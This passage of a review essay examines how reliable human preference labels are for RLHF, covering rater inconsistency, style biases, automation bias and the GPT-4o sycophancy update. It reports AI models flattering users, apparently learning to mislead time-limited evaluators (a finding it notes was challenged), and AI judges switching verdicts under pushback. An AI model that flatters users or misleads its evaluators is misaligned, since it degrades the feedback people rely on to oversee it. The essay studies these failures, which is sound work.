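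Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, made a similar comparison with AI-written answers. They recruited 33 people through a graduate computing course and used 720 pairs of answers from a dataset Anthropic had released. Each person scored answers one at a time from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, chose between the same answers in pairs. They could also say they had no preference.

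The preference implied by a person's scores matched their direct choice 60 per cent of the time. In about 12 per cent of cases the two were opposites, and in the rest the person had a preference in one task but not in the other. Two different people choosing directly between the same answers agreed almost as often, 59 per cent of the time, but they gave opposite verdicts more often, in 19 per cent of cases.

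Dsouza and Kovatchev did not have people do the same task twice, which might have produced some of these mismatches too. They also deliberately left "quality" undefined, so someone could have been thinking of accuracy one day and politeness another. But raters in commercial projects also work on different days with vague instructions.

At least a constructed preference reflects something that the person considered. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the matter. The political scientist Philip Converse found evidence of these in 1964 by comparing the answers that the same people gave to the same survey questions at different times. On several political issues the correlation was so low that many people seemed to be answering at random. They may have wanted to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. (Unstable answers don't prove that someone has no opinion,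 since a person with firm views might interpret a vague question differently each time.)

### Scoring the same greeting three times

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF has inherited both problems, and that developers should find out whether labels are preferences before debating how to combine them. They divide raters' responses into four types and propose four tests of consistency. A researcher can give a rater the same item again later, reword it, reverse the order of the two answers, or compare the rater's judgements on different items that involve the same value. If her answer changes over time, she may have no attitude. If it changes with the wording, she is probably constructing a preference. A change when the order is reversed suggests she is taking shortcuts, and conflicting answers across items suggest she has no settled position.

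These tests do not detect differences in how raters interpret the question. If one rater always took "helpful" to mean informative and another always took it to mean emotionally supportive, both would pass.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first test to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored answers from AI models. They found 44 cases in which one person's scores for identical answers, from the same model to the same prompt, differed by at least 15 points. They sorted these cases by hand.

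| Type of response | What it reflects | Example of one person's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | Whatever considerations stand out at the time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or carelessness | A reply that merely repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 |
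| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not a settled one | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 |

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted only the inconsistent ratings, so their results do not show that more than half of all ratings are non-attitudes. They report that 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical items, or 20 per cent, received scores at least 15 points apart. An appendix gives 55 per cent for a pool of 43,933 pairs, but that pool may well include different answers to the same prompt, which a rater would have good reason to score differently.

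The sorting also relied on the researchers' idea of what people could care about. They classified all 18 inconsistent scores for greetings, thanks and similar remarks as non-attitudes, because they couldn't think of a preference that anyone might have about such remarks. That makes these scores non-attitudes almost by definition. An identical greeting might also deserve different scores at different points in a conversation, although it is hard to believe that a reply to "Hello" deserved both 10 and 100.

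For the wording test, Ghafouri and colleagues used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI model from 0 to 100. They found seven pairs of similar requests and judged that three asked for the same thing in different words. On these three pairs, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71 per cent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17 per cent. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a reworded version.

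But the rewording had much less effect on the averages. For the reactor, the average score fell from 80 to 65. For the other two pairs, it changed by about a point or less, so people who scored the second wording higher must have roughly balanced those who scored it lower. Pooling the answers therefore hides most of the individual inconsistency on these two pairs.

### Leaving out the inconsistent raters

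Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistency does not always cancel out, and that leaving out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 per cent of requests. Their analysis worked as follows:

1. They used AI models to sort the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy.
2. For each rater, they compared how widely her scores varied within a theme with how widely they varied across requests picked at random from everything she had rated. The more her scores varied within themes, the more inconsistent they considered her.
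3. They divided the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half.
4. For each request, they repeatedly drew five raters and checked whether most of them had scored it above 50. They did this with all the raters, and then with each half separately.

According to the paper's appendix, using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11 per cent), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7 per cent). The headline figure of 18.6 per cent may be the sum of the two, although only the first is the result of leaving out inconsistent raters.

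A bigger problem is that raters can look inconsistent on this measure without contradicting themselves. Suppose one rater gives every request about self-harm a score of 90, while another gives 10 to a question about warning signs and 95 to a request for methods. The second rater's scores vary more within the theme, so she looks less consistent, but she may be paying more attention. Li and colleagues had chosen requests that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful rater's scores should vary. This may also help explain why the less consistent half gave scores 13 points lower on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a bias towards permissiveness.

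Li and colleagues also favoured borderline cases. They aimed to have almost two-thirds of the requests fall in the middle three of eleven levels of harm, where a small change in who votes can easily change the majority. The figure would probably be lower for a more ordinary set of requests. Their participants rated single requests, whereas most raters in RLHF choose between two answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many RLHF tasks probably draw on stable preferences, particularly when one answer is clearly better. They also agree that someone who would choose A in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference worth training on. They leave open whether filtering raters would produce a better reward model. They worry mainly about ambiguous questions and questions of value, such as whether an answer about politics is neutral.

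Random answers from people who have no opinion do limited damage. If people choose at random between two greetings, a reward model trained on enough of their labels will give the greetings about the same score, which seems right. The damage is greater if a company interprets an even split as a deep disagreement about values, or if the wording of its question pushes people who have no opinion towards the same answer.

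### Raters who defend the answer they rejected

In *Aligning to Illusions*, a single-author preprint, Wu (2026) adapted the choice blindness experiments to RLHF. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI-written answers from Anthropic's data. After each of ten of these choices, a new page presented an answer as the one they had selected and asked them to explain why it was better. On four of the ten pages, it was the answer they had rejected.

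They objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 per cent went unreported, and 39 of the 50 people reported none. As in the earlier experiments with faces, some people may have noticed and said nothing. Wu argues that this makes no difference to the company, because a rater who notices and keeps quiet produces the same corrupted label as one who doesn't notice.

But in ordinary RLHF nobody swaps the labels, and a rater's failure to notice a swap doesn't show that her original choice was uninformative. A shopper who doesn't notice that the cashier packed the wrong coffee may still have had a good reason for choosing the one she did.

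Some of Wu's own results suggest that the original choices contained information. On 69 of the 200 swapped trials, the explanation described the answer the person had first chosen, even though only the other answer was on the screen. Another 42 explanations described the answer swapped in, and 71 were too vague to match to either ("Good response. I like it"). AI models sorted the explanations, which were then checked manually. Among the explanations of unreported swaps that were specific enough to match to an answer, 62 per cent matched the original choice. These people remembered something about the answer they had picked, which would be surprising if they had clicked without reading, but what they remembered may not have been why they picked it.

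The participants agreed with the labels already in Anthropic's data only 56 per cent of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50. This finding is less dramatic but more worrying for RLHF. If one answer in each pair really is better, and the old and new raters make random mistakes equally often, this much agreement implies that each picks the better answer only about two-thirds of the time. They may also have disagreed because they wanted different things, in which case each person's preferences could be stable. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same people to judge the same pairs again after a delay, which Wu leaves to future work.

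The missed swaps do suggest that a company shouldn't rely on catching errors by showing raters their old labels. Wu describes one such error, a bug in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset, and says that correcting it changed the preferred answer in almost half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data manually, months after the dataset's release.

### Testing AI judges

Companies can use AI models instead of human raters to compare answers. Wu tested fifteen of these AI judges on 200 pairs of answers. Each model chose an answer and gave its reasons, then received a calm message claiming it had chosen the other one. Nine of the models went along with this no more than 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six between 4 and 33 per cent of the time.

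The model's first reply was still in the text it was processing, so it could catch the error by checking that reply, as a person could by checking her notes. In another version, the models first stated their choice without giving reasons. Four of them then accepted the false message significantly more often, with DeepSeek-R1's rate rising from 1.5 to 52 per cent. Six still rejected it almost every time.

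Disagreement had a much larger effect. When the message described the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better, the median model switched 91 per cent of the time. Wu excluded two models from this result because of a coding error. A judge that nearly always switches is not giving an independent opinion, although it can be reasonable to reconsider a close call when someone disagrees. In ordinary use, though, nobody argues with an AI judge about each verdict, so this finding doesn't show that its first verdicts are bad. All fifteen models are also older than the leading models of late 2026.

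### Flipping labels on purpose

The last experiment tested how unreliable labels affect a reward model. Wu took 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's data, flipped up to half of the labels at random, and trained two kinds of reward model on the results. The average gap in score between the chosen and rejected answers halved when 16 per cent of the labels were flipped for the smaller kind, and 33 per cent for the larger. But accuracy, meaning how often the reward model scores the chosen answer higher, changed little. In the smaller model it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of labels flipped, and by 4.5 points with 30 per cent.

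Wu is right to warn that a company that monitors only accuracy could miss serious corruption, but the result is mostly what the Bradley-Terry model predicts. In the earlier example, where 80 per cent of people prefer A, flipping 22 per cent of the labels would halve the gap without changing the ranking.

To see whether the smaller gaps matter in practice, Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on the unflipped labels then scored the picks. The more labels were wrong, the less the picks improved on choosing at random. With half of them wrong there was no improvement, because labels flipped at random half the time contain nothing to learn. The corrupted models' own scores for their picks kept rising as the number of answers grew, which Wu calls an illusion of optimisation. But that rise would be expected even if the scores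 were meaningless, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of 32.

Flipping the 30 per cent of labels where the answers were closest in score nearly destroyed the reward model's ability to separate good answers from bad, while flipping the 30 per cent where they were furthest apart did much less harm. This result is harder to explain, because one would expect a wrong label on a clear case to be more misleading. Wu suggests that reward models learn most from close calls. If the result holds up, unstable preferences are a greater concern, because people are probably least consistent when two answers are nearly equal. The experiment needs repeating on larger reward models, since the two tested were far smaller than those that companies typically use.

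Wu chose how many labels to flip, so the experiment shows the effect of each error rate but doesn't measure how many labels in real datasets are effectively random.

### What the label is for

How much unstable labels matter also depends on what a company wants from its raters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possibilities:

- Extension: raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases that the designers have no time to consider.
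- Evidence: raters supply evidence about something, which may be a fact or the opinions of a community.
- Authority: raters have some right to decide how the AI model behaves, because they represent the public.

Coyne does not discuss raters who contradict themselves, but the same contradiction has different consequences in each case.

OpenAI's researchers took the first approach in 2022, when they wrote that they were aligning a model to their own preferences. They generally did not select raters who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. Under this approach, a rater doesn't need an opinion about greetings as long as she can apply the company's policy on them. If she gives the same greeting 10 and then 100, at least one score is a mistake, and the designers can correct it by looking at the greeting themselves. But this works only if the designers would give the same answer twice.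 If their preferences depend on how the question is asked, the raters have no fixed judgement to apply.

If labels are evidence about a fact, such as whether an AI model gave the right dose of a medicine, a rater who gives inconsistent answers is like an unreliable thermometer. A company can average many raters' labels if each rater is right more often than not and they don't all make the same mistakes. It can also reasonably give less weight to raters who contradict themselves.

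Labels collected to learn a community's opinions need different treatment, because the company may also want to know when people have no opinion. Suppose most people have no view on whether an AI model should repeat a swear word from a song. If every rater has to choose, the labels might split evenly and make the community look sharply divided. Letting people say they don't mind, or asking them again a month later, would give a more accurate picture.

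Under the third approach, a label can count even if the rater would have chosen differently next week. Similarly, a vote in an election counts even if the voter was undecided until that morning. However, if the wording of a question determines the raters' answers, whoever writes it decides the outcome and the raters have little authority of their own. This is a real risk. Wu cites *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, which describes three studies of people's choices, as evidence that simple changes in wording or display can shift raters' preferences.

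Filtering out inconsistent raters is also much harder to justify if their role is to represent other people. Coyne argues that such raters have authority only because they are a random or representative sample, and removing some of them could make the sample unrepresentative. If less consistent raters are more permissive, as Ghafouri and colleagues report, a company that excluded them would make its AI model stricter by ignoring the people who wanted it to be more lenient.

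## What sways human raters without their noticing?

A bias that raters share can do more harm than random error. Suppose that 60 per cent of raters would prefer the shorter of two answers if they judged on quality, but 30 per cent of all raters pick the longer one regardless of quality. Only the other 70 per cent judge on quality, so the shorter answer gets 42 per cent of the labels (0.7 × 0.6), and the reward model wrongly learns to score the longer answer higher. If the 30 per cent had clicked at random, the shorter answer would still have won, with 57 per cent.

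Collecting more labels reduces random errors but makes this problem worse. A majority of five raters would choose the shorter answer 35 per cent of the time, but a majority of 101 would do so only about 5 per cent of the time.

A bias towards longer answers does most damage when two answers are close in quality. If raters would otherwise prefer the shorter answer 60–40, the preference reverses when just over one in six of them always picks the longer one. Reversing an 80–20 preference takes more than three in eight. A reward model that has learnt to reward length may also do so on subjects that no rater saw.

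Most of the research on raters tests whether an influence changed their judgements, but not whether they noticed it.

### Length and formatting

Chatbot Arena is a website where people ask two unnamed AI models a question and vote for the better answer. Longer answers may win votes because they are long or because they contain more. LMSYS (2024), the group that published the site's rankings, tried to separate these explanations by adding measures of style to the Bradley-Terry statistical model. The gap between two answers' scores then depends on the quality of the two AI models and on the differences in the answers' length, headings, lists and bold type, each multiplied by a weight. A computer finds the weights that best fit the votes.

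Length was the dominant style factor, according to Arena, the company behind the site. After LMSYS controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. In a later version of the analysis, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues estimated the effect of length at 0.24, about eight times that of headings. An answer one unit longer on their scale would win 56 per cent of the votes against an otherwise equal answer.

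But this method gives each AI model a single score for quality. If a model writes an unusually thorough answer to one question, the analysis may attribute the extra votes for that answer to its length.

To isolate style, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had an AI model rewrite answers to add words, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest the same. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Averaged over the five features, people slightly preferred the version with less of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model tended to score the version with more of it higher (0.36).

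Some of what looks like raters' bias may arise when reward models learn from raters' labels. In a sample of the training data, people chose the answer with a list 65.5 per cent of the time when the other had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when the other had none. Bharadwaj and colleagues think that reward models exaggerate weak patterns like these.

Their rewriting was sometimes clumsy, though. In one example, "reduces stress" became "notable reductions in cortisol levels associated with stress". People might reject padding like that and still fall for something subtler. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tested spoken conversations, reports that human judges did favour longer responses, by 12.9 per cent, but hardly cared which response came first. (Shoppers in the stocking study might have done better with something to listen to.)

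Choices alone don't show whether people knew that length had swayed them. Chen and colleagues did not measure awareness. Bharadwaj and colleagues had raters justify each choice in writing but analysed only the choices.

### Sounding right

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave AI models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the answer was assertive, and fewer when it was cautious. The researchers needed their own check because the instructions changed more than the tone. For example, cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

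Raters also seemed to let an overall impression affect their judgement of particular qualities, as Nisbett and Wilson's students did with the teacher's accent. When Hosking and colleagues gave raters an answer to a different question, they marked it down for factual accuracy as well as relevance, although its facts should have been no worse. The researchers suspected that this happened subconsciously, but they did not measure whether raters were aware of it.

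A more recent experiment suggests that tone still matters. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people read messages from a "worker" placing puzzle pieces on someone else's instructions. They rated the worker's brief, generic messages 77.6 out of 100 for correctness, although it placed only 36 per cent of the pieces correctly. The rating fell to 67.3 when the messages were more detailed, and to 56.1 when they were also hedged. People who read the hedged messages were also better at telling correct placements from wrong ones.

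These people noticed the tone, since they rated the hedged messages as much less confident. But they may not have noticed how it affected their ratings of correctness.

If confident wrong answers get good ratings, training might teach an AI model to produce them. Wen and colleagues reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people a limited time, for example three to ten minutes, to judge whether an answer was correct. After RLHF, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 per cent on questions about long stories and 18 per cent on programming problems, although the model had become no better at either task.

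Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the code. The code cut the stories so short that in 86 to 88 per cent of cases the AI model didn't have enough information to find the correct answer. The reward model never received the stories. Under those conditions, training could reward an answer only for sounding right. Chandna and colleagues reran one version of the story task with the full stories and a newer AI model, and this time RLHF raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent.

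According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues defend their setup by saying that human evaluators often have limited information too. That is true, but a company would be unlikely to train an AI model on questions about stories it couldn't read. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, so they haven't shown that people were any better at spotting wrong answers than Wen and colleagues reported. But they have undermined the claim that ordinary RLHF produces wrong answers that are hard to spot, though they accept that the danger is real in principle.

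### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in raters' comparisons of answers, which Anthropic had collected to make its models more helpful. They described the answers by features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then used a regression to estimate how well each feature predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors, though raters also tended to favour truthful answers.

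But if the user is right, a good answer will agree with her. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore separated claims that deserved agreement from claims that did not. An AI model judged the users' claims and scored how far each answer agreed with them. In a check, its verdicts matched human labels about 92 per cent of the time.

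The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 10.6 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | 14.5 | 14.2 | 4.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | 3.4 | 23.4 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, people chose the more agreeable of two answers 59 per cent of the time, a modest preference that was stronger when the user had the facts right. In Community Alignment, which was collected from people in five countries to study differences in values, there was hardly any preference. These results limit the earlier finding, because much of what Sharma and colleagues detected may have been approval of answers that agreed with users who were right.

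Chatbot Arena is the exception, as its users favoured agreement most strongly when the AI grader judged their moral claims to be invalid, though the grader's moral judgements are open to question. These users were also voting on answers to their own questions, whereas Anthropic's raters only imagined that they had written the requests.

If most of the claims in the training data deserve agreement, a reward model may learn to reward agreement with all claims, even those that don't deserve it. Sycophancy also has sources other than training on human preferences. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a description of the user just before the question, 14 AI models agreed inappropriately about seven percentage points more often, with no new training.

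*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives indirect evidence on whether people notice when agreement sways them. In the study, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either took their side or did not. Those it sided with rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, became surer that they had been right, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet in their written comments they mentioned the model's objectivity about as often as the other group did.

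So they probably didn't think of it as a flatterer. But the comments show only what people chose to mention, and each person used only one version, so nobody could compare the two. The comparison was also rather lopsided, because Cheng and colleagues had told the other version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Its users may have rated it lower because its criticism was unfair.

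Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, avoided this problem by including an ordinary version of the AI model. They had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of four versions. On a separate test in which a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, a version told to put accuracy first finished with 81.9 per cent correct answers, against 59.6 per cent for the ordinary version. But the people in the discussions rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower for respect on a five-point scale, and 0.52 points lower for trust.

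Naveed and Fain told two versions of the assistant to be more sycophantic, but people rated them no higher than the ordinary version. Perhaps the ordinary version was already agreeable enough, since it sided with users on 72 to 80 per cent of test questions about their opinions. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the accurate version's disagreement or the way it disagreed. Participants also never saw the accuracy test, so the result does not show that they would knowingly choose a less accurate assistant.

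### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". By Sunday the 27th, the company could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

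OpenAI partly blamed user feedback. The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. It did not say how much each change had contributed. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had given a simpler explanation, that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

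User approval also misled OpenAI when it tested the update. The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers had correctly sensed that something was wrong, but they hadn't identified the problem as sycophancy.

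This case is good evidence that feedback can push a model the wrong way, but weaker evidence that people fail to notice flattery, because a thumbs-up doesn't show why the user gave it. Some users may have taken the praise for an honest opinion, while others may have known it was flattery and enjoyed it. Chandna and colleagues also point out that user feedback differs from the judgements of annotators employed in standard RLHF. An annotator comparing answers to a stranger's question has less reason to enjoy an answer that tells the stranger he is right.

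### What feedback gets right

The same research contains good evidence that human feedback works. When an answer had been written for a different question, Hosking and colleagues' raters gave it the lower score more than 97 per cent of the time. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal and 0.64 on whether it contained factual errors. These results are consistent with raters being reliable when a fault is obvious and less reliable when it takes work to find.

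Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment also counts in favour of feedback. Training with their reward model made the AI model much more accurate, even though the reward model had learnt from general human preferences rather than an answer key for the stories. In a working paper on Chatbot Arena votes, the economist Elhadi Caoui estimates that improvements in models' intelligence account for 61 per cent of the average user's gain, and 71 per cent for coding. If these estimates are right, voters were mostly rewarding substance.

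Raters may also have sensible reasons for some of their preferences about style. Chen and colleagues found that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time, probably because some users had asked the AI model to make fun of them. Headings and lists can make an answer easier to read. *Judging the Judges* (2026) checked this possibility with two people and 30 pairs of answers. They favoured the formatted version in 57 per cent of their verdicts, but two people are too few to settle the question. The paper defines bias as "a systematic preference that human readers do not share". That definition may work for AI judges, but it excludes any bias that all human readers share.

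### Telling a bias from a preference

Sometimes the raters' task shows whether an influence on them is a mistake. Hosking and colleagues asked raters to find factual errors, so a confident tone that hid those errors made them worse at the task. There is no similar standard for how long or warm an answer should be. For those features, one could ask whether raters would stand by their choices if they knew what had swayed them.

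Simply asking them whether length or tone had an influence won't be enough, given how readily people search their own thoughts for bias and find none. A better experiment might go like this:

1. Give each rater many pairs of answers, some of which differ in only one feature. To vary confidence, for example, researchers could swap words such as "may" and "definitely", the method that *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) uses.
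2. Ask her how often she chose the more confident answer when nothing else differed, and ask an observer to guess the same thing.
3. Show her the true figure, and ask whether she wants to keep those choices or change them.
4. Have her judge new pairs a few weeks later.

The second step would test awareness, and the last two would test endorsement. If a rater is surprised by the figure but happy to keep her choices, the influence was unnoticed and yet she endorses it. If she changes them, and goes on choosing differently weeks later, it was probably a bias by her own standards. (She might also change them because the researcher seems to expect it, so a comparison group should see a neutral fact about their choices instead.)

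Researchers should also test how much the answers help their readers. A rater might defend longer answers because she thinks readers learn more from them. If a test shows that readers don't learn more, her preference is based on a mistake, even if she sincerely endorses it.

The rater who chose the sympathetic answer for the nervous presenter and called it more useful might learn from such an experiment that its warmth had swayed her. She could reasonably reply that someone in a panic needs warmth before he can use advice. But if the warmth had also kept her from noticing that the advice was bad, she would presumably want to change her label.

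## Can people who supervise AI systems tell when the system has swayed them?

A rater compares two answers, and nobody tells her which one to pick. A supervisor often has the machine's verdict in front of her while she decides whether it is right. To oversee the software that ranks her applicants, for example, the recruiter has to do three things:

1. Judge each applicant herself.
2. Compare her judgement with the ranking.
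3. Notice if the ranking has replaced her judgement.

The last step depends on self-knowledge. Suppose the software's ranking made the top applicant's answers seem sharper to the recruiter than they were. She sees that her verdict agrees with the software's and takes this as confirmation. To realise her mistake, she would have to know what she would have thought without the ranking, and the shoppers in the stocking study could not answer that kind of question either.

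Being influenced isn't always a mistake. If the software is usually right, she should give its ranking some weight and sometimes knowingly defer to it. The danger is that she defers to the ranking while believing she has checked it.

### Following wrong advice

Researchers studied automation bias in aviation long before chatbots existed. In 2012 Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 studies from aviation, healthcare and other fields. They pooled results from studies of clinical software and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. A doctor who would get 20 of 100 cases wrong without the software would get about 25 wrong if it gave wrong advice on all of them.

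A more recent experiment found a much larger effect. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

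| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists made mistakes 55 per cent of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 18 per cent when it was correct. But the researchers had made up the suggestions, and a hospital probably wouldn't keep using a product that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40. The figures also don't show how well the radiologists would have done without any suggestion.

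*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading radiographs, does include that comparison. The readers gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's feedback, and could then change their answer. Compared with their unaided reading, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 among students) when it was wrong. Answering first may have helped them resist bad advice, though the two studies differed in many other ways.

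People who agree with an AI's wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors saw an AI's suggested diagnosis during some consultations. The suggestion was wrong in 51 of these, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 (57 per cent). In other consultations, the AI ran in the background and the doctors didn't see its suggestions. It was wrong in 47 of these, and the doctor made the same mistake in 19 (40 per cent). The difference could be due to chance. If these rates are typical, about seven in ten of the doctors who matched a wrong suggestion would have made the same mistake anyway, and none of them could easily tell whether they were in that group.

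People may also follow wrong advice knowingly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists, who categorised breast scans and recommended what to do next. When the AI's estimate was wrong but the trainee chose the right category, 19.4 per cent of the recommendations still followed the AI. The paper describes this as surrendering autonomy. But these trainees still held a correct judgement when they set it aside, so some may have noticed the conflict and decided that the AI was probably right, which is a different failure from not noticing its influence.

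Supervisors can also reject correct advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied doctors looking for signs of disease in the gullet. In 16 per cent of cases they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong, while in about 5 per cent they were right despite a wrong suggestion. Urging these doctors to distrust the AI could easily have done more harm than good.

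The most reassuring evidence comes from a trial with real patients, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. Some doctors had help from a chatbot before seeing a patient. A classifier could not reliably distinguish their notes from other doctors' notes, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot wholesale. But the comparison covered the notes as a whole, so it could have missed doctors who followed the chatbot in a few cases where it was wrong.

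### Learning a machine's bias

All these studies measure what people did, not whether they knew what had influenced them. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, measured both. In one experiment, 120 people watched a cloud of moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. On each trial they gave their own estimate, then said how much weight to give an algorithm's answer, and then saw that answer. They worked with three algorithms for 30 trials each. One was always correct, one averaged 25 points too high, and one was erratic but not biased in either direction.

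The biased algorithm changed the estimates that people made before seeing its answers. Those estimates averaged 0.6 points too high at the start and 2.7 points too high when people worked with that algorithm. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm, for longer, and their estimates averaged 5 points too high. The accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

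A supervisor who forms her own view before seeing the system's output is not fully protected from its influence. By the thirtieth applicant, a recruiter may have learnt from the software's first 29 rankings what a good applicant is supposed to look like.

Glickman and Sharot also asked people how much each algorithm had influenced them. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but by the researchers' measures the two had influenced them equally. The researchers conclude that people were unaware of the biased algorithm's strong effect on them.

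That conclusion needs some qualification. To call the two influences equal, the researchers had to compare an increase in bias with a reduction in error, which are different things. The average shift was also only two points, while people's estimates were typically wrong by about 15. Nobody could have noticed such a small shift by introspection, just as no shopper could have detected the effect of position from a single choice. Because people answered on a scale, we also can't tell from the experiment what share of them noticed the bias.

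Another of their experiments showed a bias passing from people to an AI model and then to other people. Fifty people glanced at groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group looked more happy or more sad. Half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. An AI model trained on their answers gave that answer 65 per cent of the time. New participants called 50 per cent of the groups more sad before they worked with the model. By the last block of trials with it, they called 61 per cent more sad, though they answered each time before seeing the model's answer. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such increase.

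The model exaggerated the bias because the labels were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with a three-point lean towards "sad", it learnt a three-point lean. When they trained it on random labels with the same lean, it called every group sad, since the lean was the only pattern to learn. The same could happen in RLHF, where a slight bias shared by raters may be easier for a model to learn than their inconsistent judgements of quality.

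### Writing with an opinionated assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a writing assistant could change people's opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without the assistant. The others saw suggested text from GPT-3, an early language model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side.

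People who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. Their opinions also shifted, but less. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant agreed that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19.

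Few people noticed that the assistant was one-sided. Ten per cent of those who already agreed with it and 30 per cent of those who disagreed said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. When asked whether it had inspired or changed their argument, 34 per cent of those who agreed with it and about 20 per cent of those who disagreed said yes.

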